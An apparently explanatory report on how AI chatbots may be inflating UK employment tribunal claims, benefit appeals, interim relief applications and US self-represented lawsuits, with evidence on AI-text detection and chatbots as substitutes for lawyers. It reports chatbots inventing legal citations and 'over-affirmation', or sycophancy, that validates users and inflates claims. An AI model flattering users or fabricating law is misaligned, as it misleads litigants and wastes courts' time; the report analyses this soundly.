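Claims had also been growing more complex for years. Discrimination and whistleblowing claims made up 60% of new cases in October 2025, up from about 30% 10 to 15 years earlier. ChatGPT had existed for only the last three of those years. The Cambridge Faculty of Law (2026) puts the share at "up to 70%", which is close to the figure for London alone.

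### How a chatbot changes one claim

Suppose a hotel dismisses a receptionist after several weeks of sick leave and still owes her £900 in holiday pay. Without a lawyer, she might claim only the £900. A chatbot asks about her health and her last months at work, then suggests that she also claim unfair dismissal and disability discrimination. It also suggests a claim of dismissal for whistleblowing, because she once told her manager that a fire door was broken.

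Each of these claims has its own legal test. For discrimination, the tribunal must decide whether her illness counts as a disability, whether the hotel knew about it and whether it led to her dismissal. For whistleblowing, it must decide whether she disclosed information about wrongdoing, whether she reasonably believed that disclosing it was in the public interest, and whether the hotel dismissed her for doing so. The hotel must answer every point, and both sides need documents and witnesses for each.

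The receptionist's holiday pay claim might have needed a hearing of a few hours, but the whole claim might need five days. In London South, she could then wait until 2029 for a decision on the £900. That is why didlaw tells people who bring their own claims that simpler ones are heard sooner. But the chatbot may be right about the disability claim, which could be worth far more than the holiday pay, and she might never have thought of it without the chatbot.

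Official statistics give a rough idea of how many complaints a case contains. In January to March 2026, about 12,000 new single claims on the tribunals' newer computer system contained 26,000 legal complaints, an average of 2.2 each. The cases that tribunals closed in the same quarter averaged two. New claims may be getting more complicated, but simple cases also finish sooner, so some of the gap would exist without AI.

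Chatbots can also add work after the claim form is submitted. When the hotel files its defence, the receptionist can ask a chatbot for a rebuttal, an application for more documents and another to strike out the defence. Judge Susan Walker, president of the employment tribunals in Scotland, reported a high volume of correspondence from people who mostly had no lawyer and often used AI. Irish Legal News' *Britain* reported that the judges at the March meeting agreed AI was also likely to be behind more requests to reconsider decisions and inflated "schedules of loss", which list the money claimants want. Clarke called the link with complexity anecdotal, so it rests on the impressions of experienced judges and has not been measured.

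An inflated schedule can make a case harder to settle. If the chatbot tells the receptionist that her case is worth £80,000, an offer of £5,000 looks insulting, even if a tribunal would probably award her less than £5,000. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* blames "over-affirmation", chatbots' tendency to validate the user's account and present modest misunderstandings as serious breaches of the law. The chatbot also has only one side of the story. Penningtons advises on such disputes and gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible.

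AI-written complaints often appear before anyone files a claim. Irish Legal News reports that The Economist described an NHS employee who used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to write a 282-page internal grievance containing 67 complaints. One in three UK employers with a growing number of workplace disputes called AI-written complaints a significant cause, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI-assisted complaints fuel workplace disputes as new employment laws loom*.

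### A hundredfold rise in emergency applications

The strongest evidence of AI use concerns interim relief, an emergency order that keeps a dismissed worker in their job, or at least on full pay, until the full hearing. It is available only for a few kinds of dismissal, mostly whistleblowing cases, and the worker must apply within seven days of dismissal. Few people without a lawyer would have known about it in time, but they can now learn about it from a chatbot the day they are dismissed.

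Clarke and Walker's *Applications for interim relief* (Employment Tribunals, 2026) reports that tribunals across Great Britain used to receive perhaps 20 applications for interim relief a year in total, and that most offices now receive about 20 a month. The applications often show signs of AI. If ten offices each receive 20 a month, the total is 2,400 a year, or 120 times the old figure. This is consistent with the 100-fold surge in The Economist's leader, though the old figure is approximate.

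Most applications fail. The worker has to show a "pretty good chance of success" at the full hearing, which judges have interpreted as nearer to certainty than to mere probability. The judge normally hears no witnesses, so if the employer gives another plausible reason for the dismissal, the worker is unlikely to win without clear evidence against it. Even if the application fails, making one lets the worker file the dismissal claim without going to Acas first.

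Each hearing should last no more than three hours: an hour for the judge to read the documents, half an hour for each side to speak and an hour for the decision. At that rate, 2,400 applications would take up about 1,200 six-hour days, or 3.5% of the sitting days that the government funds, so they can't account for most of the backlog. But the law requires tribunals to hear them as soon as practicable, so staff often postpone other people's hearings to make room.

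### Invented cases and the courts' rules on AI

In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a taxpayer without a lawyer appealed against a penalty for failing to tell the tax authority that she owed capital gains tax. She gave the tribunal nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had supposedly won with similar excuses, but none of them existed. The tribunal concluded that AI had generated them and accepted that she hadn't known this. It dismissed her appeal because she had no reasonable excuse for failing to report the tax. It did not punish her for the citations, but said that checking invented cases wastes public money and leaves less time for other people's cases.

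Courts are harder on lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they submit. In 2026 the High Court found that solicitors at Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, had sent it misleading letters in support of an application to remove an insolvency practitioner from office. AI had made up a legal provision, and nobody had checked it. The case ended in a public admonishment and a referral to the solicitors' regulator, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Employment Law Alert UK* (2026).

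If a litigant in person relies on a false citation, a judge can ignore it, order the litigant to pay some of the other side's costs or, in a serious case, strike out the claim. Employment tribunals order costs sparingly because each side normally pays its own, whoever wins. Litigants in person do not face the threat of referral to a regulator.

The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI to judges in December 2023 and has revised it since. According to the guidance, a chatbot may be the only help some litigants have. Judges who suspect someone has used one can ask what checks the person made, and should tell them they are responsible for what they put before the court.

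Clarke and Walker took much the same position in June 2026. They do not object to AI in principle, but litigants who use it must keep their submissions concise, relevant and accurate. Tribunals can limit the number of pages or words. If the documents are still too long to read in the time available, the judge will ask each side to choose the most important ones and will consider only those. The presidents' guidance covers only interim relief, and judges must take it into account but are not bound by it.

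These limits deal with length better than a ban on AI would, because nobody has to prove who wrote the text. They suit a three-hour hearing at which the judge makes no findings of fact. A strict page limit is riskier at a full hearing, because it could exclude the only email that proves discrimination.

### Benefit appeals and money claims

People can appeal decisions about their benefits to the Social Security and Child Support Tribunal. It received 46,000 appeals in April to June 2026, 55% more than in the same months of 2025, according to the September issue of *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. Press reports have put the rise since 2022 at over 60%, which is possible if they compare the latest quarter with one in 2022 that had fewer than about 28,700 appeals. But that figure is misleading about when the rise happened, because appeals were fairly stable from spring 2022 until September 2025,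 and the total for 2025–26 was only 10% higher than the year before.

ChatGPT had been available for almost three years before appeals rose sharply, so its release alone can't explain the timing. Chatbots may only recently have become good enough, or familiar enough, to have an effect. Appeals about Universal Credit rose by 48%, those about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, by 52%, and those about Disability Living Allowance by 187%. Anyone can use a chatbot for any of these, so a change in how officials decide Disability Living Allowance claims is a more likely reason for the much larger rise there. The ministry's statisticians say it is too early to tell whether the overall trend will continue.

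Claimants won 60% of the appeals that the tribunal decided at a hearing, the same share as a year earlier. Cases that closed in the quarter were 37 weeks old on average, so most began before the surge and provide little evidence about the new appeals. Open appeals had risen 63% to 129,000, although the ministry may have overcounted by about 5,000.

Appeals about support for children with special educational needs, which parents usually bring against councils, rose by 23% in 2025–26 to a record 29,000. Immigration and asylum appeals fell by 21% in April to June 2026. Their number depends heavily on how many cases the Home Office decides, just as benefit appeals depend on decisions by the Department for Work and Pensions.

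The evidence on online money claims, which people use to recover unpaid debts or deposits, is weaker. County courts received more claims in April to June 2026 than in any quarter since the current series began in 2009 (Rose, *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*, 2026). But this total includes far more than online claims by individuals. Debt collection companies file claims in bulk with their own software, so unpaid bills could produce a record total even if nobody used a chatbot. Cases are moving somewhat faster, although claimants still wait more than a year for justice (Legal Futures, *Don’t be fooled by the civil court statistics*, 2026).

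### Who bears the delay?

A long wait usually hurts a worker more than a large employer. Catriona Ball brought a claim on behalf of her husband, who died in 2024, weeks after leaving a job he believed was making him ill. No judge will hear it until 2029, and she described being "stuck in this grief and managing legal issues", Harrison reports. Solicitors told the Work Rights Centre that some clients had given up and others had accepted much less than they might have won.

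Real Employment Law Advice says some employers may use the delays to "wait out" a claimant who can't face two or three more years of proceedings. Lawyers also told the charity that companies use the time to frighten litigants in person with threats about costs. Lord Hendy, a barrister and Labour peer, said the delays deny justice as much as the former tribunal fees did.

Employers with a good defence lose from delay as well. The founder of a technology start-up told The Guardian that he expected to spend £30,000 on lawyers before a tribunal heard a former employee's claim, according to Internetua. He believed AI had written the claim and the dismissal was fair, though no tribunal had ruled on either point yet. A small firm may spend less by settling for a few thousand pounds than by defending a claim and winning. NHS trusts, councils and schools are employers too, so public money pays for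 many of these defences.

Evidence also gets worse with time. In a case against the clothes shop Moss Bros, so many witnesses had left the company that the judge decided a fair trial was impossible and struck out the worker's claim without ruling on its merits. Tribunals sometimes cancel hearings at the last minute because no judge is available, and claimants who have hired a lawyer for the day may then have to pay again.

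## How much of the rise is due to AI?

In the UK, there is good evidence that the public uses AI to write to public bodies, fair evidence that letters have become longer and harder to answer, and little evidence that AI has increased the number of letters. People who blame chatbots for a backlog often make all three claims together.

To show that people use AI, a public body needs a reliable way to identify AI text or honest answers from the people who write to it. Invented court cases and 20-page rebuttals that arrive within half an hour prove that some people use AI, but not how many.

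To show that letters have become longer, a public body needs page counts for similar letters from before and after chatbots became popular. Many offices could get these counts from their old emails, but most of the UK evidence comes from staff's memories.

Showing that AI has increased the number of letters requires an estimate of how many would have arrived without it. Even an accurate count of AI-written letters does not provide that estimate. If everyone who used a chatbot would have written anyway, AI could have drafted every letter a council received without increasing the total. The count would also miss letters that people wrote themselves, but only because a chatbot had told them that an ombudsman exists.

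### The 84 suspected cases

Schmitz and colleagues' study of agentic flooding is the broadest survey of the problem, covering 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and the courts. For each country and area, Google's Gemini model searched the web for services that might be facing a surge, and found 2,288 candidates. Gemini then gathered evidence on nearly all of them and recommended which to keep. Schmitz reviewed the recommendations himself.

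A service had to pass three tests:

- AI had to have a plausible way of making the service easier to use, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- An official statement or another good source had to show that demand had changed. A rising graph was not enough.
- An official or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper or a legal journal, had to have attributed the change to AI.

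Only 84 services in 11 countries passed, or fewer than 4% of the candidates. The requirement that somebody had blamed AI excluded the most.

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources blamed it in the other 26. The study included only services where someone had blamed AI, so this doesn't mean that 69% of officials with growing workloads blame it.

Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time. The study classed 50 cases as showing more requests, so at least half of those lack such figures.

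Some of the rises also began before the release of ChatGPT, so something else must have started them. AI may have accelerated them later, but a graph of total demand can't separate its effect from that of a new law, a recession or a pandemic backlog. Schmitz and colleagues therefore don't claim that AI caused any particular rise, or say how much it contributed.

They argue that anyone who rejects AI as an explanation has to believe that many sources in different countries independently made the same mistake. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the sources may not be independent. Officials read the same news, and AI is a convenient explanation for a backlog because it lets them avoid blaming the minister who set the budget or the manager who runs the office. But many of these officials have probably seen the letters themselves, and in one German social court case some letters were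 over 4,000 pages long.

The selection rule probably misses many cases. Local Government Lawyer reports that Schmitz thinks the true number of affected services is likely higher. Staff may not notice AI in a short online form, and an office that never discusses its workload in public could not qualify. The researchers also wrote all instructions to Gemini in English, which may have made the search less thorough in other languages.

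The rule could also include false cases, because an official's guess counts as an attribution once a newspaper has printed it. No second person checked Schmitz's classifications. He followed the model's recommendation 98% of the time, but nearly all the recommendations were to remove a service, so this is weak evidence of how well he and the model would agree on borderline cases.

Collecting more examples will not fix these problems. *When AI floods government services*, from the Dutch research institute TNO, invites people to submit their experiences to a database that TNO is building with the Hertie School. An office that has noticed nothing unusual has little reason to respond, so the database will not show what share of offices are affected.

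#### The British examples

The study's two named British examples are online money claims and consultations on local plans. It classes both as showing a rise in the number and complexity of requests. Neither is a good test of whether AI increases the number of requests. Unpaid bills can raise the number of money claims, and the number of responses to local plans depends on how many councils are consulting that year, how many homes they propose to build and how controversial the plans are.

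Schmitz had earlier made a dashboard of rising demand that might be due to AI. Computer Weekly cites one example from it, British benefit appeals, which did not rise sharply until almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

### Lawsuits without lawyers in the United States

American court records allow a better test because they go back many years and show who had a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which at least one side had no lawyer had stayed at around 11% for almost two decades.

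| US financial year | Cases without a lawyer on at least one side | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 such cases in 2026 by May, a faster pace than in 2025.

The pattern of the increase fits AI well. Almost all of it came from people who chose to sue. Cases with an unrepresented plaintiff rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while those with only an unrepresented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The rise was also concentrated in kinds of case that people already often brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights and foreclosure. There was almost no rise in patent and securities cases, where a well-written complaint is only a small part of the work. In all but six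 states, there were more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Each case also created more work. Before chatbots, the court's log of a self-represented case had an average of 16.9 entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in the first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, the average was 23.3. The number also rose in cases with lawyers, by 23%, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Cases did not take longer to finish.

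Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect. They have no group of Americans without access to ChatGPT to compare with, because everyone got access at the same time, so they can only compare the years before and after its release.

#### Could the economy or politics explain it?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that filings began to rise in 2021, as household debt was growing. It argues that people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But those people would be defendants, and the number of cases with only an unrepresented defendant fell. Hardship could still lead people to sue, for example to stop a foreclosure, so the economy could still explain some of the rise.

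The article also points to the Trump administration's 2025 cuts to federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left more people to bring their own cases. This may explain part of the jump in 2025, the largest in the series, but not the 15% rise in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

A second study of the same courts, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), helps answer both objections. It analysed about 2.8 million filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about three points a year afterwards. There was no clear jump at the release itself, which is consistent with people taking up chatbots gradually. The share of these plaintiffs who asked the court to waive its fee fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so growing poverty is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise.

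However, the studies differ on how common it was to go without a lawyer just before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson puts the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer at 13.1% in the last year before ChatGPT, already above the long-run average of 11.3%. Shah and Levy, who leave out mass litigation and also count defendants, found a share of 11.6% in 2022, close to normal. If Cohen-Sasson's figure is the better one, about a fifth of the rise from the long-run average happened before ChatGPT was available.

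#### Is there enough AI text to account for the increase?

Cohen-Sasson also scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented people for three features associated with AI: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before chatbots existed, so the study measured how much the share of high-scoring complaints had grown since then. That share grew by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI-written text. This difference is some evidence that the score detects AI.

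A rough calculation suggests that AI-written text alone does not account for the increase. US federal courts received an average of 4,152 filings a quarter from plaintiffs without a lawyer before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so about 35% of the later filings were additional. If 13.9% of the later filings were AI-written, and nobody would have made them without AI, they would still make up only about two-fifths of the additional filings.

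The score may miss many AI-written complaints, and some people may take a chatbot's advice but write the complaint themselves. Otherwise, something other than AI caused most of the increase. AI probably raised the number of lawsuits, as the timing, the kinds of case and the text all suggest, but these studies do not show by how much.

The effect on British public bodies could also be larger or smaller than the effect on US federal courts. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts than in federal ones because the rules there are simpler. Schmitz and colleagues expect the opposite across services, because services that were harder to use deterred more people, whom a chatbot can now bring in. Starting a federal case costs $405 and requires a formal legal complaint, whereas an email to an MP is free and was never very hard to write. If Schmitz and colleagues are right, the American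 increase is a poor guide to how much AI increases emails to MPs, but a better guide to its effect on employment tribunal claims.

### Two billion requests a year?

Data from AI companies could show how often people ask chatbots about government. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed about 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products from 6 to 19 April 2026. They sorted the non-work interactions using the categories of a US government survey of how people spend their time. In the United States, the share of AI conversations about government services and civic duties was almost 20 times the share of time people spent on them.

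Schmitz and colleagues, citing this study, put the share of requests that concern government at about 1%. Freedman uses that share to estimate around 2 billion such requests a year for Gemini alone. He doesn't give the total he used, but it would have to be 200 billion requests a year, or about 550 million a day.

That total is plausible. The Gemini app had over 900 million monthly users in May 2026, so 200 billion requests over a year would be about 18 per user each month. The study also covers AI Mode, a part of Google Search with over a billion monthly users. If the total includes both products, the average would be about nine requests per user each month, or more if some people use both.

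The 1% is less certain. Google's classifier put 73% of artificial test conversations in the correct broad category, and human reviewers judged 98% of its labels for real conversations reasonable. But for a category this small, even a low error rate matters. If the classifier wrongly labelled one in every 200 other conversations as government business, half of the 1% would be mislabelled.

Even if Freedman's 2 billion is right, it is a worldwide figure and mostly does not concern complaints. *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* (Armstrong, 2026) gives Google's breakdown of government and civic use: 40% concerns licences, fines, fees and taxes, 26% civic duties such as voting and jury service, 16.5% finding government services and rules, and 15% social services. The largest group could include both people who want to contest a fine and people who want to know how to pay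 one.

If 3% of the 2 billion requests come from the UK, and one in 20 of those is part of writing a letter to a public body, that makes 3 million requests. If each letter takes five requests, because people ask for changes, that makes 600,000 letters a year. Both percentages are guesses, and different ones could easily make the answer ten times larger or smaller, but this estimate is still much more useful for discussion than the 2 billion total.

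Some of these requests may save public bodies work. About half of the conversations about government happen outside normal working hours. Someone who finds out which form to use from a chatbot at 10 p.m. may not need to ring the council the next morning.

### Can staff recognise AI text?

Staff who suspect a chatbot wrote a letter often go by its length, stock phrases, headings and bullet points, or a sudden change from the sender's usual style. An invented court case is much stronger evidence, but many AI-written letters don't contain one.

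All the weaker signs occur in human writing too. Solicitors write long letters with headings, and campaign groups have always supplied stock phrases. Among the American complaints, Cohen-Sasson found all three AI features in 2.1% of those made before ChatGPT's release and 8.3% of those made after it. If people still write that way on their own as often as they did before, about a quarter of the later complaints with all three features would have had them without AI.

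Software can do better, at least on unedited text. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal text. The 800 older complaints largely answer this objection, since they are legal text and Pangram raised almost no false alarms on them. But lawyers wrote most of the complaints in the sample, so the test is weaker evidence of Pangram's accuracy on letters from ordinary people. The article also cites Stanford research in which detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers, and a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Somebody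 who rewrites a chatbot's draft in their own words may therefore escape detection.

These results concern software. Caseworkers may judge better or worse, but they rarely find out whether they were right, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

This matters for figures such as the half of emails that Hollie Wickens believes involve AI. If staff in an office suspect AI in exactly half of its letters, the true share depends on how many AI-written letters they miss and how many others they wrongly suspect. The table shows this with invented error rates.

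| AI-written letters that staff spot | Other letters that staff wrongly suspect | True share of AI-written letters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 5% | 82% |

In the middle row, 33 of every 100 letters are AI-written. Staff spot 30 of them and wrongly suspect 20 of the other 67, so they suspect 50 in total. When staff suspect half of all letters, the true share could therefore be anywhere from a third to four-fifths, even if everyone agrees on what counts as AI-written.

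Trends in these estimates are also unreliable, because staff may get better at noticing AI. In Ben Worthy's surveys, FOI officers thought AI had assisted 5% of requests in January 2025 and 11% a year later. If they spotted 40% of AI-assisted requests the first time and 88% the second, the true share would have been 12.5% both times. AI use probably did grow over that year, but we can't tell from the surveys how much of the apparent doubling was real.

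An office could cheaply measure its false alarms by mixing 100 letters from 2021 with 100 recent ones, removing the dates and asking caseworkers to mark the ones they think AI wrote. If they mark 15 of the old letters, they wrongly suspect about 15% of letters written without AI. To find out how many AI-written letters they miss, the office would also need letters it knows a chatbot wrote.

### An experiment with parking penalties

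An experiment could show how many extra letters AI has caused, which better detection could not. Parking penalties would suit such an experiment well because a council knows how many drivers could have complained. If challenges rise from 1,500 to 2,000 per 10,000 penalties, the council can rule out a rise in the number of penalties as the reason. Nobody has a similar count of the grievances people might take to their MP.

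The council would randomly divide drivers who receive a penalty into two groups. Both would get the usual letter explaining how to challenge it, but one group's letter would include a link to a free chatbot that helps people write a challenge. The council would then count the challenges and ask a random sample of drivers in both groups, including those who paid, whether they had used AI. The results might look like this:

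| | Usual letter | Letter with chatbot link |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Used a chatbot | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Challenged the penalty | 2,000 | 2,300 |

In this invented example, 1,000 extra chatbot users led to 300 extra challenges. If chatbots have the same effect on the 1,000 drivers who used one without a link, AI accounts for about 300 of the 2,000 challenges in the usual group. If there were 1,500 challenges for every 10,000 penalties in 2022, the total has risen by 500, and AI caused about 60% of the rise.

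The council could use the same experiment to test whether letters become harder to answer, by recording the length of each challenge and the minutes staff spend on it. It should compare everyone in each group, not just the drivers who used AI, because people with complicated cases may be more likely to ask a chatbot for help.

The weakest assumption is that both kinds of chatbot user respond alike. A driver who looks for a chatbot unprompted may already be determined to fight the penalty and would have written anyway. If so, AI has caused less than 60% of the rise. The council could check by asking drivers in the usual group what they would have done without a chatbot, though people can't always answer such questions accurately.

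## Does a chatbot work as a free lawyer?

A chatbot can do enough of a lawyer's work to help some people win cases they might otherwise have dropped or lost. There is no good evidence yet that it improves a typical complainant's chances. People who follow bad advice from a chatbot usually bear the consequences themselves.

### People who had no lawyer to begin with

The argument for chatbots starts with how few people can get a lawyer. Legal aid pays for lawyers for people on low incomes, but in 2013 the government removed it from most disputes about employment, debt and welfare benefits in England and Wales. Some housing cases still qualify, but 44% of people lack local housing advice, according to an article from the University of Sussex.

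The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers, published the largest survey of legal needs in England and Wales. It covered 17,688 people and 34 kinds of legal issue in 2023. Two-thirds of adults had faced at least one issue in the previous four years, and almost a third of those had not had it adequately resolved, according to New Law Journal's *Legal needs not being met* (2024). That is more than 22% of all adults. The share with an unresolved grievance against a public body must be much smaller, because the survey also covered disputes with private firms and matters such as wills.

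Legal Futures' *People becoming less likely to seek professional help with legal issues* reports that people had become less likely to seek such help since a similar survey in 2019. Compare the Cloud's *UK's AI legal tools face a standards vacuum, regulator finds* lists cost, complexity and not knowing where to turn as common reasons people go without professional help. A chatbot helps at least a little with all three.

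Rent increases show how rarely people use some rights. Private tenants in England can ask a tribunal to decide whether an increase is fair, but only about 0.1% do so, according to *Why the Government's flagship rent policy won't survive contact with AI* (Loosemore, 2026). *Landlords secure full rent increases in just 28% of cases* (Loc, 2026) reports that landlords got less than they had asked for in 71.6% of 74 tribunal decisions in September 2026. The tenants who apply may have the strongest cases, so the rest would probably do less well, but it's hard to believe that only one tenant in a thousand has a case worth bringing.

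A chatbot can tell a tenant that a tribunal exists and which form to use. It can also supply the words that oblige an official to act. A partially sighted resident who asks the council for larger print may get a polite refusal. If she asks for a "reasonable adjustment" under the Equality Act 2010, the council has to consider a legal duty. She is entitled to the same thing either way, but a busy official is more likely to recognise the second request.

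A UK survey found that a quarter of young people use AI for their legal needs, according to Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026). Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab, which worked on the survey, said people were turning to AI for all kinds of legal problems. The Court of Appeal has called the use of AI by litigants in person "entirely understandable", but warned against relying on the citations it produces, as Today's Family Lawyer's *In D (A Child) (Recusal), Court of Appeal sets aside a recusal* reports.

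### Two tenants and a possession order

Linda Foster and Richard Hitchens, both in their seventies, are tenants of Wargrave on Thames Housing Association in Berkshire. They had to pay rent, a service charge, and separate charges for electricity and water. They stopped using their underfloor heating because they believed it was unsafe, and stopped paying the electricity charge, according to Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order*. The association said this broke the tenancy agreement and went to court to get the flat back.

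The association won at trial. The judge made a suspended possession order, which lets tenants stay only while they meet conditions set by the court, typically paying off what they owe. The couple appealed to the High Court without a lawyer. *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026) reports that they could not get legal aid or afford legal advice, so they borrowed money from Hitchens's brother and paid £124 a month for a year's subscription to an AI legal research tool.

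Their argument depended on a few words in the tenancy agreement. The association had used the electricity charge to recover the cost of power for communal facilities as well as for heating the flat. The tenants said the agreement did not allow this. Mr Justice Sweeting agreed that the charge did not cover communal electricity, so the association could not recover everything it had claimed. Both sides then accepted that the possession order could not stand.

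The tenants had used the AI tool to find earlier cases, research the law and prepare their submissions. In a separate ruling on costs on 19 November 2026, the judge said the tool had made "a real contribution to the proper presentation" of their case (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*). He ordered the association to pay the £1,488 subscription but substantially cut the couple's claim for their own time.

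The association had argued that the subscription was an overhead, and that making the association pay for it could affect many other cases involving litigants in person. Sweeting replied that it would be odd if lawyers could use their own AI on a case while litigants in person effectively could not. He said other litigants would not automatically recover the cost of their subscriptions, and a court will decide each time whether the expense was reasonable and proportionate.

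This is probably the best British evidence that AI can stand in for a lawyer, because the judge had read the submissions and called them careful and reasonably focused. But it is only one case, and the couple might have won without the software. The dispute also suited AI unusually well because it depended on the meaning of a short text and very little on disputed facts.

Sweeting pointed out that the couple had paid for a specialist legal tool rather than using "a general or free LLM". If they had lost, they would have had to repay Hitchens's brother the £1,488 and would probably have owed the association's legal costs too.

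### How accurate are ordinary chatbots?

Tests from 2025 found that general chatbots often gave incomplete or wrong answers about UK law and consumer rights. The law firm Linklaters asked models 50 questions in ten areas of English law, and its lawyers marked the answers out of ten for substance, citations and clarity. In February 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 6.4, up from 4.4 for the best model in October 2023. In November 2025 the consumer group Which? published a test of six AI tools, which scored between 55% and 71% overall on 40 questions about subjects such as money, law and consumer rights.

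Both tests are poor guides to the chatbots of late 2026, which are much more capable than the models tested. The tests also used complete questions written by experts. Someone with a real dispute may leave out the date of a letter or the clause that decides the case, and even a very good model can then give the wrong advice.

Lyle Hopkins, an Oxford doctoral student, noticed chatbots improve while he was disputing a £1,091 demand from his energy supplier, SSE, over a defunct meter. He told Rose (2026), in *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*, that he started with an old version of ChatGPT, which hallucinated a lot and was bad at checking the law. He later used Anthropic's Claude Fable, which he found "great".

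Hopkins used AI to prepare a bundle of more than 100 pages, a legal argument and a plan for cross-examination. When SSE served evidence late, he answered it within a day. He presented the case himself against a barrister. The judge declared that he did not owe the money and awarded him £750 for distress and inconvenience. The judge also noted that Hopkins had produced the necessary documents wherever SSE had challenged him to prove something, so good record-keeping may have helped him at least as much as legal argument.

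Part of Hopkins's claim failed. He wanted £250 for damage to his credit score, but the judge found that he had not proved any loss and doubted that the law recognised such a claim. Hopkins said that if Fable had been available from the start, he would have left that part out, added harassment and asked for about £5,000. No court has tested that version, so it is unclear whether it would have been a stronger claim or would only have asked for more money.

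People who do not check a chatbot's citations still risk relying on invented law. Nearly Legal's *AI issues in the First Tier Tribunal Property Chamber and Upper Tribunal* (2026) describes a tribunal case in which somebody entered the same wording into an AI tool a second time and got a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. Asking a chatbot again is therefore a poor way to verify a citation. The submission in that case also cited a real decision that did not support the point.

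Some complaints cite real overseas judgments, which are harder to spot than invented ones. Deborah Evans of LLG gave the example of "great" case law from Canada, according to Internetua's translation of The Guardian's story. A resident who searched for such a case would find it, and would notice the problem only if they knew that it does not bind English courts.

### A lawyer who agrees with you

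The "over-affirmation" that Penningtons Manches Cooper sees in tribunal claims is what AI researchers call sycophancy. One cause is that developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Hopkins had good reason to be pleased with AI, but warned that current models tend to give people the answers they want to hear and called this dangerous.

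Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that his manager dismissed him over one late report. He does not mention two written warnings, perhaps because he thinks they were unfair. The chatbot may reasonably say that he has a strong case on those facts. A solicitor would probably ask to see the disciplinary letters before judging the case, and might then advise him to look for another job rather than pursue it.

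He could get a more useful answer by pasting in the warnings and asking the chatbot to write the employer's defence. This would take a minute, but he has little reason to try it if he is sure he is right.

A start-up founder who complained to The Guardian that "everyone's got a free lawyer" expects to spend £30,000 defending a dismissal. He says he dismissed the employee for poor performance. He infers from the wording and tone of the employee's claim that AI wrote it, and he may be right.

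The Guardian's story gives only the employer's side. The employee may have left out damaging facts, or the founder may have dismissed him unfairly. Even if AI wrote the claim, it caused the £30,000 bill only if the employee would otherwise have dropped the matter, or if it made the case longer.

Advice also involves judging which points to drop and when to settle. The University of Sussex article argues that AI gives renters legal information but not the strategy landlords get from solicitors, who know which arguments are likely to work. These judgments can also be personal, as in Hopkins's case. SSE had offered him more than the court eventually awarded, but he refused because the offer would have stopped him from speaking publicly about what had happened, and he seems to have no regrets.

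#### When a weak claim is worth making

A chatbot that encourages a weak claim is not always giving bad advice. According to Loosemore, the average rent in England is about £1,500 a month and rises by 4% a year, applying to the tribunal costs £47, and a decision takes more than four months on average. The tenant does not have to pay the increase while waiting.

A 4% increase on a monthly rent of £1,500 is £60 a month, so a four-month delay saves the tenant £240. After the £47 fee, the tenant is £193 better off even if the tribunal allows the whole increase. A chatbot that recommends applying would be right about the tenant's finances, even if the case were hopeless. The landlord loses the £240, and the tribunal has one more case to decide.

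### Who pays for bad advice?

Bad advice costs little in a complaint to a council or an ombudsman. It also costs little in employment tribunals and small claims (generally those worth up to £10,000), where the loser rarely pays the winner's lawyers. In larger court cases, overly optimistic advice from a chatbot can cost the user thousands of pounds.

Judges may sympathise with people who have no lawyer, but can still order them to pay costs. According to EGi's *Court orders litigant in person with disability to pay costs* (2024), the court in *Nationwide Building Society v Ramsey* (2024) ordered a disabled litigant in person to pay the costs of a misconceived application, and the judge said that neither disability nor the lack of a lawyer was a "trump card". The case did not involve AI, but a litigant who blamed a chatbot would probably fare no better.

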